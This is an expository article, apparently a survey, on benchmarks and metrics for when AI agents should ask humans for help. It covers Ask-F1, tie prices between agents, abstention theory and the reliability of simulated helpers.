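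GPT-5.5 improved the most on the software tasks, passing 32% of them. Across both kinds of task it passed 29%, the highest in the table. As of June 2026, Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard doesn't list GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 has the top score there with 27.7%, though the margin of error is about five points and four models share first place. All of these models now have successors, so the scores are a better guide to how the metric behaves than to what current agents can do.

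### Better questions through training and instructions

Trinh and colleagues also used the metric to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of each kind. In each run, the model gained 0.3 points for a question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also received the share of blockers it had found, which added 0.25 per blocker in a task with four. In such a task, a question raised the expected reward if it had more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. That threshold is more lenient than Ask-F1's once an agent's Ask-F1 score is above 0.3.

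Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench*, their announcement of the benchmark, that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on 30 held-out database tasks and by 17 points on 30 held-out software tasks. Training a model on only one kind of task also improved the questions it asked on the other.

The reward did not include task success, yet the pass rate rose too. This is good evidence that better questions lead to more success on HiL-Bench, which is designed so that success depends on the answers. It is weaker evidence of a general skill, because the same answering program judged the questions in training and in the test, so the model may have partly learned which phrasings that program accepts.

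Instructions alone can have a larger effect. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, passed 7% of tasks with its default settings. When it was given a separate tool for asking and told that it must ask or fail, it passed 53%, and its questions per run rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Similar tuning raised the pass rate of Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, from 3% to only 15%.

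Instructions and a new tool produced a sevenfold improvement in GPT-5.5, which makes it hard to maintain the original paper's conclusion that poor help-seeking is a flaw in the models themselves, at least for that model. But the instructions also suited the test unusually well. One version told agents not to rely on answers implied by the existing code, which is safe on HiL-Bench because the code there never contains the answer to a blocker. In an ordinary project, the same rule would make the agent ask its user about things it could have looked up.

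### Lowest Ask-F1, highest pass rate

Among the four models in the original experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest Ask-F1 on software tasks (30%) but the highest pass rate (9%). This can happen even if an agent must resolve every blocker to pass, mostly because useless questions lower precision, and so Ask-F1, without stopping the agent from solving the task. Claude asked 4.7 questions per task to Gemini's 2.7, and many of the extra ones were useless. Its recall was almost the same as Gemini's, 35% against 36%.

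How the resolved blockers are spread across tasks also matters. If ten tasks have four blockers each, an agent that resolves two blockers in every task has a recall of 50% but passes no tasks. An agent that resolves all four in three tasks and none in the other seven has a recall of only 30% but can pass three tasks.

The database results show how large this effect can be. If Claude Opus 4.6 resolved each of four blockers independently with probability 0.61, it would resolve all four in 14% of runs, and in at least one of three runs on 36% of tasks. It passed 39% of tasks. The same calculation for GPT-5.4, whose recall was 23%, predicts a pass rate below 1%, but it passed 17%. Its useful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks where it found every blocker.

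Chance also affects these scores. Claude's lead over Gemini on the software tasks is about six tasks out of 150, and pass@3 credits an agent with its best run of three. GPT-5.4 scored 1% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 2%, both within the 5% that the benchmark's checks allowed without any questions.

The remaining explanation is that some agents make better use of the answers. GLM-5.1 passes about as many tasks as Gemini with a much lower Ask-F1, and Scale AI says on the leaderboard that this is because GLM asks fewer questions but uses the answers more efficiently. The published ratios don't support the claim that GLM asks fewer questions. To reach 55% recall with 21% precision, it must have asked about ten questions per database task, more than Gemini's 6.6.

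A test can measure how well an agent uses answers separately from how well it asks questions. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) divides each search task into checkpoints. For the checkpoints where the agent asked something, it reports the share where the agent asked the right question and the share where it asked the right question and then passed the checkpoint. The difference is the share where the agent asked the right question but did not pass.

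*FDE-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. An agent running GPT-6 Astra was planning a shop's stock and asked whether it had to use stock in the same city before buying from suppliers. It then submitted a plan that bought an item from a supplier while the local warehouse still held 327 units. The question counted towards the agent's recall, but the plan scored zero.

### Reasonable questions that nobody registered

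Precision depends on someone's list of what was worth asking. In FDE-Bench, engineers who had delivered 49 real customer projects listed the 266 requirements they had needed to find out in conversation. Agents then questioned a simulated customer. For each of the 18 systems tested, between 60% and 69% of the questions matched none of the listed requirements that the agent had covered.

Some of those questions surely wasted the customer's time, but a careful engineer also asks questions whose answers turn out not to matter. The people who wrote the list knew how the project ended, which the agent doesn't know when it asks. A sensible check that gets the answer "no, that's fine" lowers precision as much as a question about something already in the instructions.

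HiL-Bench's scoring is partly justified because agents can usually pass its tasks when they have all the registered answers, so an unregistered question is rarely necessary for passing. But an unregistered question may still be worth asking if it concerns something the tests don't check, such as whether a change will inconvenience another team. An agent that noticed a real problem the annotators had missed would lose precision for asking about it.

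One remedy is to sort the misses. *Asking What Matters* (2026) compares each question with both a shortened software bug report and the full original. It separates questions that the short version already answers, questions that only the full report answers, and questions that neither answers. Only those that the short version already answers are clearly the agent's fault.

Another way to score a question is to test whether its answer would change the output. Fang and colleagues have a language model write three programs for each of two plausible answers to a candidate question, then run all six on the same inputs. They keep the question if the majority outputs for the two answers differ on at least one input. A question about the time zone of the sales report would pass this test, because orders placed at 9 p.m. would move from one day to the next.

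Fang and colleagues use the test to choose questions, but an evaluator could also apply it to unregistered questions before counting them as errors. This would need some caution, because the test discarded some questions that were on the list. With GPT-5-mini, removing the test raised recall from 34.6% to 38.9%. The researchers also note that a failed test doesn't prove that the two answers are equivalent.

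### Blockers of unequal importance

Recall counts every blocker equally, which is defensible on HiL-Bench because missing any one of them should make the agent fail. In most work, though, some gaps matter far more than others. For example, an agent that asks about the wording of three buttons but not about which customer records to delete has a recall of 75%.

Li and colleagues found that the value of an answer depends on which others the agent has. They gave GPT-6 Astra randomly chosen portions of the answers on four projects and scored the results on a scale where the solution the customer had accepted scores 1. The average score was 0.06 with no answers, 0.35 with half of them and 0.87 with all of them. The last quarter of the answers produced half of the total gain. One project scored zero in every run with up to half the answers, and 0.97 with the full set. Giving each blocker a fixed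 weight couldn't describe that project's scores, though four projects are too few to establish a general pattern.

Across all 49 projects, ranking the 18 systems by Ask-F1 still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the quality of their work (a correlation of 0.88). Recall alone did almost as well (0.83). Precision had no detectable relationship with quality, but it may still be useful. It varied only from 31% to 40% across the systems, compared with 45% to 85% for recall, so any relationship would have been hard to detect. Precision is also meant to measure the customer's wasted time, which the quality of a finished plan doesn't include.

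### When the agent could have looked it up

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, late October 2026) adds a source of information besides the user. Agents carry out 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone and receive a record of 3,051 things the phone's owner has done. Each detail missing from a request is either in the record or available only by asking the owner. If the owner asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the record shows which restaurant, but the agent has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

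Recall is the share of the details available only by asking that the agent obtains. Precision is the number of those details it obtains divided by its total requests for information, so it falls when the agent repeats a question or asks for something already in the record. In about four in ten tasks there is nothing to ask about, so any question is a mistake.

Without special prompting, all seven models asked too little. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 47.7% of tasks, but it obtained only 44% of the details that were available only by asking. Some agents noticed that a detail was missing and guessed it, while others didn't notice, including one that booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had already filled in. A fuller record led agents to ask fewer needless questions but didn't help them notice what was still missing. For Qwen3.8-27B, recall fell from 33.6% to 21.2% as the record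 grew.

The researchers then required the agent to look for gaps that the record couldn't fill and ask about them before starting work. The last column shows Ask-F1 scores calculated from their figures.

| Model | Clarification step | Success rate | Recall | Precision | Messages to the user per task | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 | 36% |
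| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 | 65% |

With the clarification step, recall more than tripled for both models and success rose, while precision fell. Ask-F1 rose in both cases because the gain in recall was much larger than the loss in precision. Whether the step benefits the phone's owner depends on how much they mind being interrupted. Sonnet 5 sent 1.13 more messages per task and completed 14.6 more tasks in every hundred, or about 0.13 of a task per extra message. An owner who thinks an interruption outweighs 0.13 of a completed task would be better off without the step, even though Ask-F1 rises by 21 points.

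## When the measures rank agents differently

In the iPhone test, Claude Sonnet 5 is better with the clarification step only if the phone's owner values an interruption at less than 0.13 of a completed task. Most pairs of agents have a figure like this, at which their scores tie. Above it the agent that asks less is better, and below it the agent that asks more. (If one agent succeeds more often and also asks less, it wins at every price.)

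Setting the two scores equal, each being success minus price times help rate, gives

tie price = difference in success rate / difference in help rate

On a success-help plot, this is the slope of the line joining the two agents' points. The 100-task example has three such steps.

| Change | Extra requests | Extra successes | Tie price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask to sparing | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |
| Sparing to cautious | 30 | 17 | 0.57 |
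| Cautious to always ask | 50 | 5 | 0.10 |

Always asking scores best when the penalty for asking is below 0.10, the cautious version from 0.10 to 0.57, the sparing version from 0.57 to 0.90, and never asking above 0.90. At a penalty of 0.7, the sparing version scores 0.64 and the cautious version 0.60, although the cautious version has the higher Ask-F1 (78% against 60%).

Ask-F1 and the other measures contain no explicit price, but on these four versions each gives the same order as some range of prices.

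| Measure | Order, best first | Prices that give the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Always, cautious, sparing, never | Below 0.10 |
| Ask-F1 | Cautious, sparing, always, never | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Successes / (tasks + requests) | Sparing, cautious, never, always | 0.57 to 0.70 |
| Fewest requests | Never, sparing, cautious, always | Above 0.90 |

Much of the disagreement between the measures therefore comes from the different, unstated penalties they place on each request for help. The ranges would differ for another set of agents, so a reader can't assign one fixed penalty per request to Ask-F1. AUGRC doesn't rank the four versions, because it scores them as one agent. But half of the coverage levels it averages over correspond to help rates above 50%, which a user would choose only if their penalty per request were below 0.10.

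The same thing happens with real models. Pu and colleagues' incomplete tasks include 100 software repairs, which each model tried three times. Counting a repair as solved if any run succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 without a user to ask and GPT-5.2 solved 69. With a simulated user, Sonnet seldom asked and still solved 79, while GPT-5.2 solved 91. GPT-5.2 asked about 250 more questions than Sonnet across the 300 runs, so the two score equally if each question is penalized by about 0.05 of a solved task. Sonnet is better only for someone who would give up more than that to avoid a question.

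### Agents that no price selects

Suppose the example included a fifth version that asks for help on 35 tasks and gets 84 right. It succeeds more often than the sparing version and asks less often than the cautious one, so it looks like a reasonable compromise.

It is never the best choice, whatever the penalty per request. Tossing a coin before each task to choose between the sparing and cautious versions would also produce 35 requests on average, but 86.5 successes. Because the number of requests is the same, this mixture scores 2.5 points higher at any penalty. Its score is also the average of the sparing and cautious scores, so at least one of those two versions must score at least as high. The same argument rules out any agent whose point lies below the line joining two others.

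Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, provide data to try this on. They tested eight language models on 382 customer-service and shopping tasks, with a simulated customer who revealed preferences only when asked. Some runs limited the agent to one, two or three questions per conversation. Each question cost one unit, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking, as judged by another language model. The table gives averages over the eight models, with full success worth 100 points of reward. The tie prices, and the costs for limits of one and two, are calculated from the published averages.

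| Questions allowed | Reward | Cost in units | Tie price with the row above (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 0 | – |
| One | 42.3 | 1.19 | 5.8 |
| Two | 45.4 | 2.13 | 3.3 |
| Three | 46.6 | 2.84 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 49.4 | 4.42 | 1.8 |

The limit of three falls almost exactly on the line between a limit of two and no limit, so it is the best common setting at few, if any, penalties. Zhang and colleagues compared the limits at five penalties from 1 to 10 points per unit, and three was never the best for the models as a group.

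They recommend asking one question at the highest penalty, 10 points per question, but their comparison leaves out the option of asking nothing. On these averages, asking nothing is best at any penalty above 5.8 points. GPT-6-Astra gains much more from each question than most of the others, so for it one question would still be slightly better than none at 10 points.

### Prices and limits

Many users would rather set a limit, on errors or on questions, than name a price. Franc and colleagues proved that, for a classifier that can abstain, these are versions of the same problem. They compare three aims:

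- minimise the total loss when each abstention costs a fixed amount;
- keep as many cases as possible while selective risk stays under a limit;
- minimise selective risk while coverage stays above a limit.

All three lead to the same kind of rule. The classifier's best prediction for input x has a chance r(x) of being wrong. The classifier keeps the case if r(x) is below a threshold and abstains if it is above. If r(x) equals the threshold, the classifier may have to keep the case with some fixed probability, as in the earlier coin toss. The three differ only in how the threshold is found. With a penalty for abstaining, the threshold equals the penalty (counting an error as 1). With a limit, it depends on how many cases there are at each level of risk.

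The coin toss would also have helped Qwen-3.7-Plus in the clinical audits. If it had sent clinicians only a random share of the audits tied at its threshold, it would have overshot its target by less.

In the 100-task example, a limit of 50 requests, a limit of 10% on selective risk and any penalty per request between 0.10 and 0.57 of a task all select the cautious version. A manager who allows only 20 requests is in effect setting the penalty between 0.57 and 0.90, perhaps without meaning to. These limits and penalties are equivalent only for a fixed mix of cases. If next month's tasks are harder, an agent with a fixed penalty will ask more often, while an agent with a fixed limit on requests will fail more often.

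Several assumptions behind the proof fail for agents that take many steps. The easiest failure to repair is that of Franc and colleagues' assumption that the distribution of cases is known. This assumption is also false for most classifiers, but a developer can estimate the threshold from data.

The proof treats each case as one decision on one input, whereas an agent's action changes what it sees next. An agent can also put off asking until it knows more. In Wang and colleagues' model of agents that share one person, suppose a missing detail is in the records with probability p and each search finds it with probability α if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

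q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and to 14% after two. The case for asking therefore gets stronger with each failure, even though the task hasn't changed.

The penalty for abstaining is also constant in the proof, whereas in Wang and colleagues' model it depends on the agent's other work and on which other questions are waiting. The proof doesn't account for agents that fail even after getting an answer.

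Finally, the proof's limits apply to averages over all cases, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited each conversation separately. A limit of one question applies equally to a conversation with one missing detail and a conversation with five. Stating the limit in the prompt can also change how a model behaves. On the shopping tasks, models with a limit of three questions incurred 10% more cost than models with no limit. A limit can't add questions by itself, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to stating the number in the prompt. This may have made it clearer that questions were allowed, which would affect models that seldom asked.

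None of this affects tie prices, which depend only on measured success and requests, so an evaluator can compute them as easily for badly designed agents as for optimal ones.

### Whose cost the price stands for

Which of two agents is better for a user depends on whether the user would set the penalty per request above or below the value at which the agents tie. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and three recent proposals base it on different things.

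Zhao and colleagues penalize their navigation robot more when the answer to its question contains more information, so asking for directions carries a larger penalty than asking for confirmation.

Zhang and colleagues penalize questions less when they matter more. In one of their examples, adapted from real runs, one agent asks a customer to confirm the only order they have, while another proposes a replacement that only the customer can approve. Each agent asks once, but the first question gets a larger penalty because the agent could have done without it. Zhao and colleagues' rule is close to the reverse, since it heavily penalizes questions whose answers tell the agent a lot, which Zhang and colleagues often penalize lightly.

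Wang and colleagues penalize the agent for the interruption, the person's time and the delay, regardless of the answer's content, so a "yes" that takes all afternoon to arrive brings a larger penalty than full directions given immediately.

Penalizing a robot for the information it receives suits a test of how much of the route it can find by itself, but someone choosing a robot to buy should care about how much of a person's time its questions take and how much delay they cause. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions make users trust an agent less, and none of the three penalties includes this loss of trust.

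There is some evidence that people mind needless questions for their own sake, which supports Zhang and colleagues' extra penalty for them even though such questions already fail to raise the reward. Two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations, matched for number of questions, and said which conversation in each pair was more tiring. Excluding ties, they chose the one with the higher overall penalty 75% of the time. The score for whether questions were worth asking predicted their choices almost as well by itself (74%), while the score for reading effort predicted 57%, which is not clearly better than chance.

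The annotators, though, read transcripts and didn't have to answer any questions themselves. The researchers also chose pairs whose costs differed by at least half a unit. The study supports how the cost ranks conversations, but it can't show that the most pointless question is exactly twice as bad as a good one. Zhang and colleagues let users decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth, but not what counts towards that cost.

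### Measuring the cost of an answer

Part of the burden that requests place on users can be measured in time. For *CowPilot*, a web agent whose user can step in during a task, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people spent 23.9 seconds per task intervening on standard tasks and 13.8 seconds on tasks of their own choosing. The agent's own work took 93.1 and 71.7 seconds, respectively.

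To turn seconds into a price, we need to know how much time a completed task saves:

price = (time to answer + time to get back to other work) / time saved by a completed task

Suppose a completed task saves someone five minutes. If a request takes only the 24 seconds needed to answer it, the penalty per request is 0.08 of a completed task, and always asking is best in the 100-task example. If the person also needs a minute to get back to what they were doing, the penalty is 0.28, and the cautious version is best. If they need four minutes, the penalty is 0.88, and the sparing version is best. The time spent answering matters much less here than the time spent getting back to work, which the CowPilot figures don't include.

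Participants stepped in when they chose to, so the timings describe intervention in a whole task and may not match the time needed to answer one request. Participants also had to watch the agent to know when to step in. When asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, they gave a neutral average rating of 4.05. They were more satisfied with a later version that did not need constant watching.

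*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) measures success against human time directly. Its agent makes tools in a game and calls a person after a set number of failures. Raising that number reduced the time the person spent helping, but on the harder task, making a stone pickaxe, that time levelled off above zero. The paper concludes that complex tasks need some human involvement. It is safer to conclude only that this agent lacked knowledge it couldn't acquire by trying again, such as which tool it needed. When success is plotted against human time, the slope is in tasks per minute, so users can compare it with the value of their time.

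Another way to estimate how much to penalize each request is to look at when people choose to ask. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 118 people how likely they would be to ask or act after requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" When there was some uncertainty, such as a second cabinet, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100. More uncertainty, such as a third cabinet, made no detectable difference. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, ratings for asking rose by about 4.5 points.

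These results roughly fit a fixed penalty per question. A blind guess fails half the time with two cabinets and two thirds of the time with three, so anyone who considers asking less than half as bad as failing should ask in both cases. To explain a separate experiment with questions like those a bartender gets from customers, the researchers fitted a model in which people ask more as their expected loss from not knowing rises. The loss at which they ask half the time is in effect an estimate of the penalty they assign to asking. But that penalty reflects the burden on the asker, and asking may be much easier than being interrupted.

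Better measurements would show whether judged units or charges for information track the time people lose. They would also settle many comparisons between agents for a particular workplace, by showing whether its price is above or below the tie price. The user would still have to judge how bad a failed task is. Timing people also wouldn't measure stress, which *The cost of interrupted work: more speed and stress*, a 2008 study cited by Zhang and colleagues, associates with interruptions.

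### What makes results comparable

Readers can calculate the penalty per request at which scores tie if a paper reports enough data, starting with the agent's success without help. Under Zhang and colleagues' limits on requests, agents kept 86–94% of the reward from unlimited asking but only 49–80% of the gain from asking, because agents that asked nothing already earned most of that reward.

The report also has to say what counts as a request and whether the help rate is per step or per trial. Without a limit, Zhang and colleagues' agents sent 2.84 optional requests per conversation, but these contained 5.39 separate questions. Company policy required another 3.44 exchanges, such as identity checks, which the main results don't count. Counting each as one unit reduces the saving from a one-question limit from 73% to 38%.

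Agents should be compared at several operating points because two agents can swap ranks along their curves. With no limit on questions, Grok-4.3 earned a reward of 57.0 points at a cost of 7.75 units, and GPT-5.4 earned 53.4 at 4.29, so Grok-4.3 ranked higher if each unit of cost deducted less than about one point. With a limit of three questions, GPT-5.4 was slightly better on both reward and cost (49.5 at 3.10, against 49.2 at 3.60), so it ranked higher whatever the deduction.

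Tie prices need their own uncertainty intervals, because dividing one small difference by another can magnify the noise in both. Zhang and colleagues also tested an agent that checks each question against a record of the user's earlier answers before sending it. This agent earned slightly less reward than an ordinary agent under the same limit, but at a lower cost, and the tie price between the two was 3.2 points per unit. The 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 5.3, so a user with a price of 3 can't tell which agent to choose.

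The 100-task example has the same problem. The sparing and cautious versions tie at a penalty of 0.57 per request because 17 of the cautious version's 30 extra requests prevented a failure. If those 30 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the tie point would run from about 0.4 to 0.7, so a test of this size couldn't show which version is better at a penalty of 0.5.

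## Who answers in the test: choosing a stand-in for the human

The cautious version's 17 extra successes depend on a helper who answers every request correctly. If some answers are wrong, the cautious version gains less from its extra requests, and the tie price falls. The tie price therefore depends on the helper as well as the two agents, and in most tests the helper is a program the evaluator chose.

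### Five kinds of stand-in

Stand-ins differ mainly in how freely they can answer. The most restricted is an oracle, which knows the right option and picks it from the agent's list, as the faithful helper in KnowNo's guarantee does. It always gives the same reply to the same list, so other researchers can repeat the test exactly. But it never makes a mistake, misunderstands, refuses, replies late or fails to reply, and it can't mention anything that isn't on the list.

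A scripted answerer takes only fixed types of question. In *DialFRED*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022) built one for a simulated household robot. The robot can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn, and the script fills in a template from the simulator's records. These answers are repeatable and always true, but simpler than what people write. For one floor lamp, the script gave only a direction, while a person wrote that it was in the corner of the room by the window. Across the data set, people's answers contained 7,915 different words.

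The third kind of stand-in is a trained expert program that takes over the controls, as in YRC-Bench and the R2-VLA tests. The agent hands over control without asking a question, so the expert has no request to misinterpret. Unlike an oracle, the expert can fail, and its failures count against the success rate. Evaluators can repeat the runs if they keep the program and the random seeds fixed. But the expert takes over instantly, even for a single step, whereas a person would first have to work out what the robot was doing.

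In the fourth kind, a language model matches the agent's questions to stored answers, as HiL-Bench's answering tool does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar stand-in for ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a story with several film and television versions. The stand-in is given the version the user meant. It replies in one sentence from a stored text, or labels the question irrelevant if the text doesn't contain the answer. This keeps the facts the same in every run and lets agents word their questions as they like. The model sometimes rejects a valid question, which introduces some accidental misunderstanding, but it never simulates a person who is absent or unwilling to answer.

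A user simulator plays a person in conversation, so it has the most freedom of any stand-in. The evaluator can keep the person's goal and knowledge the same in every run, but the wording will vary. Most simulators are told to cooperate, and they do so reliably. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools for someone, checked 312 simulated replies and found 4 wrong ones (1.3%). For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), which tests customer-service agents, annotators read 194 conversations and found 4 (2.1%) in which the simulator's errors could have prevented success. Results with simulators like these are close to results with a perfect helper. A simulator also can't report how tiresome the questions were, so *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) surveyed people who had used an agent about this.

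All five kinds of stand-in are usually built to answer immediately. One exception is the script in the October 2026 study of agents buying supplies, which made the person available only during some periods.

Most stand-ins also speak only when the agent asks. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried a simulated user who could reject a finished answer and explain what they had meant. Their agent, REVOIR, estimates how much the user's reply to a question would improve the result, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. With this user, REVOIR often estimated that asking first was no better than answering and being corrected. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost stopped asking under most of the methods they tried. A stand-in that doesn't correct the agent's mistakes can therefore make questions look more valuable than they would be with an attentive user, at least where mistakes are easy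 to undo.

### What a fallible helper does to the score

When the helper finishes every task the agent asks about, the earlier formula that combines the agent's successes with the helper's can be rewritten as

success rate = 1 − generalised risk − help rate × helper's error rate

The help rate here is trial-wise. The table applies the formula to the 100-task example.

| Version | Generalised risk | Help rate (trial-wise) | Success, helper always right | Success, helper right 80% of the time |
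|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 40% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Sparing | 22% | 20% | 78% | 74% |
| Cautious | 5% | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| Always ask | 0% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The cautious version now has the highest success rate, so it beats always asking even with no penalty for requests. Its lead over the sparing version shrinks from 17 points to 11, which lowers the penalty per request at which the two tie from 0.57 to 0.37.

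Subtracting a price for each request shows why the tie price falls by exactly 0.2:

score = 1 − generalised risk − (price + helper's error rate) × help rate

A helper who is wrong 20% of the time has the same effect on the ranking as raising the penalty per request by 0.2. A test with a nearly perfect stand-in therefore favours agents that ask a lot. Readers who expect a less reliable helper can correct for this by adding the helper's error rate to the penalty they use.

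The formula assumes that the helper's errors don't depend on the task, but a task that is hard for the agent may be hard for the helper too. Suppose the helper is still right on 80% of all tasks, but on 90% of the tasks the agent would get right alone and 65% of the tasks it would fail. The sparing version's success rate falls to 71.5% and the cautious version's to 81.3%. Always asking stays at 80%, so the cautious version's lead over it shrinks from five points to about one. Evaluators can still use the formula if they measure the helper's error rate on the tasks each agent asks about, but that rate will differ between agents.

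The effect of a helper's mistakes is harder to predict when the agent makes several requests in a task. Each extra answer is another chance for the helper to ruin the task, but the agent may also notice a wrong answer and recover. Evaluators have to run such tasks with a worse helper to measure the effect.

### Experiments with worse helpers

In *ReSpAct*, Dongre, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this on 134 household tasks in a text simulation, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent completed 85.3% of tasks when the simulated user had a correct plan and gave accurate answers, and 88.8% when a human expert answered instead. Incomplete or ambiguous answers lowered the simulated-user result to 52.9%, and random information lowered it to 32.1%. Dongre and colleagues also call the random answers misleading, although they didn't choose them to deceive the agent.

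An agent with the same model but no way to ask completed 79.4% of tasks. Being able to ask raised that rate by about 6 points with an accurate user, but lowered it by about 27 with a vague user and 47 with the random one. Bad answers therefore ruined many tasks that the agent could have done alone. The prompt contained worked examples with user replies, which may have taught the agent to trust any reply.

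Even the 6-point gain depends on what the stand-in knew. When Dongre and colleagues gave hints about likely object locations to the agent that couldn't ask questions, it completed 83.6% of tasks. Most of the benefit of asking could therefore have come from learning where things are in the house, which a real householder may not remember.

In the older *DialFRED* experiment, Gao and colleagues withheld half the answers to one type of question at a time. Their agent had learned what to ask through reinforcement learning, with a small penalty for each question, and it shifted towards the questions that still got answers. When location answers were withheld half the time, location questions fell from 65% to 47% of the total, and direction questions rose from 21% to 38%.

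The agent's success rate in unfamiliar rooms dropped from 33.6% to between 32.2% and 33.0%, depending on which answers were missing. An agent that asked at random couldn't adapt, and its rate dropped from 28.4% to about 26%. With 1,363 tasks, differences of a point or two may be chance, but the change in what the agent asked is too large to be chance. A test with a perfect helper can't show whether an agent adapts to missing answers.

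Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made their simulated user inattentive by giving each question a 20% chance of a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR plans by simulating the user's replies, and it always assumed the user was attentive. It still gave the most accurate answers when allowed only one attempt, with both of the Llama 3.1 models tested. In further runs with the smaller model, the researchers raised the chance of a dismissive reply to as much as 90%. REVOIR and a variant that asks whatever would most reduce its uncertainty held up well, while agents that simply reasoned in text before each step got noticeably worse.

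This inattentive user is probably too easy to deal with, because each reply is drawn independently. An agent that asks twice has a 96% chance of getting at least one proper answer, but a person who doesn't remember something usually won't remember it a minute later.

A poor stand-in can also harm training. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a method that rewards a language model for asking questions that draw informative answers. In the main experiment, GPT-4o played the user, and the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and scored 0.80 for its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, played the user instead, those figures fell to 46% and 0.68. This is probably because some of the small model's replies contradicted what the user was supposed to want, so good questions earned little reward. Training with a somewhat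 larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the user worked almost as well as training with GPT-4o, so the stand-in doesn't have to be a leading model.

### Users who are accurate but difficult

Users can be difficult even when the information they give is correct. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for four kinds of difficult user. Some ask for services that don't exist, some go off topic, some lose their temper, and some send terse or unfinished messages. A second program tracks which facts the user has conveyed and ensures the agent eventually gets them all. The table gives success rates on 89 booking tasks, averaged over four runs.

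| Agent's model | Cooperative | Unavailable services | Off the subject | Impatient | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8% | 62.4% | 57.3% | 69.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 54.8% | 49.4% | 47.5% | 48.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3% | 47.2% | 27.2% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6% | 16.9% | 9.8% | 26.7% | 14.7% |

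Difficult users lowered nearly every score, but the five models ranked in the same order in every column. On a second set of 157 airline and shop tasks, Llama and Qwen3-30B swapped places, but the order was again the same for all five kinds of user. The choice of tasks therefore affected the ranking more than the user's manner did.

The gaps between models did change, with GPT-4.1-mini's lead over Qwen3-235B growing from 15 points with cooperative users to 32 with users who strayed off the subject. These models have all been superseded, and their scores were far apart to begin with, so a difficult user might still reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

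A simple prompt doesn't reliably produce a difficult simulated user. When Shim and colleagues only told a language model to be impatient and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini completed 92.4% of the booking tasks, almost the same as with a cooperative user. It completed 80.1% with their full simulator. An evaluator who adds "be difficult" to a prompt and sees no drop in success may have barely tested how the agent handles difficult users.

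### Helpers who are out, busy or tired of being asked

Robotics researchers were modelling unreliable helpers well before language-model agents existed. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, considered a robot that gets lost in an office building and asks people where it is. Earlier models had assumed an oracle who was always present and always right, at a constant cost per question. Rosenthal and colleagues gave each person a location, a cost of being asked, an availability (the chance that they answer at all) and an accuracy (the chance that an answer is right). Each request then has three possible outcomes:

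chance of a right answer = availability × accuracy

chance of a wrong answer = availability × (1 − accuracy)

chance of no answer = 1 − availability

In one simulation, a person was available 70% of the time and, when available, answered correctly half the time. The robot therefore got a right answer to 35% of its requests, a wrong one to 35%, and none to 30%.

An ignored request does less damage than a wrong answer, because the agent can still try the task itself. If the helper in the 100-task example ignores 20% of requests but is otherwise right, the sparing version succeeds on 74.4% of tasks, the cautious version on 88% and the version that always asks on 92%. The version that always asks still ranks first, whereas it falls to second when the helper gives wrong answers to 20% of requests. Readers therefore can't predict the ranking if an evaluator reports only that the helper "failed"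 on a fifth of requests.

Rosenthal and colleagues don't penalize a request that nobody answers, reasoning that it bothered nobody. Under that rule, the sparing and cautious versions still tie at a penalty of 0.57 per request, because unanswered requests reduce the gains and the penalties by the same proportion. If unanswered requests are penalized too, the versions tie at 0.45. Penalizing them seems more realistic for a message on someone's screen, which they may read and ignore, than for a knock on the door of an empty office.

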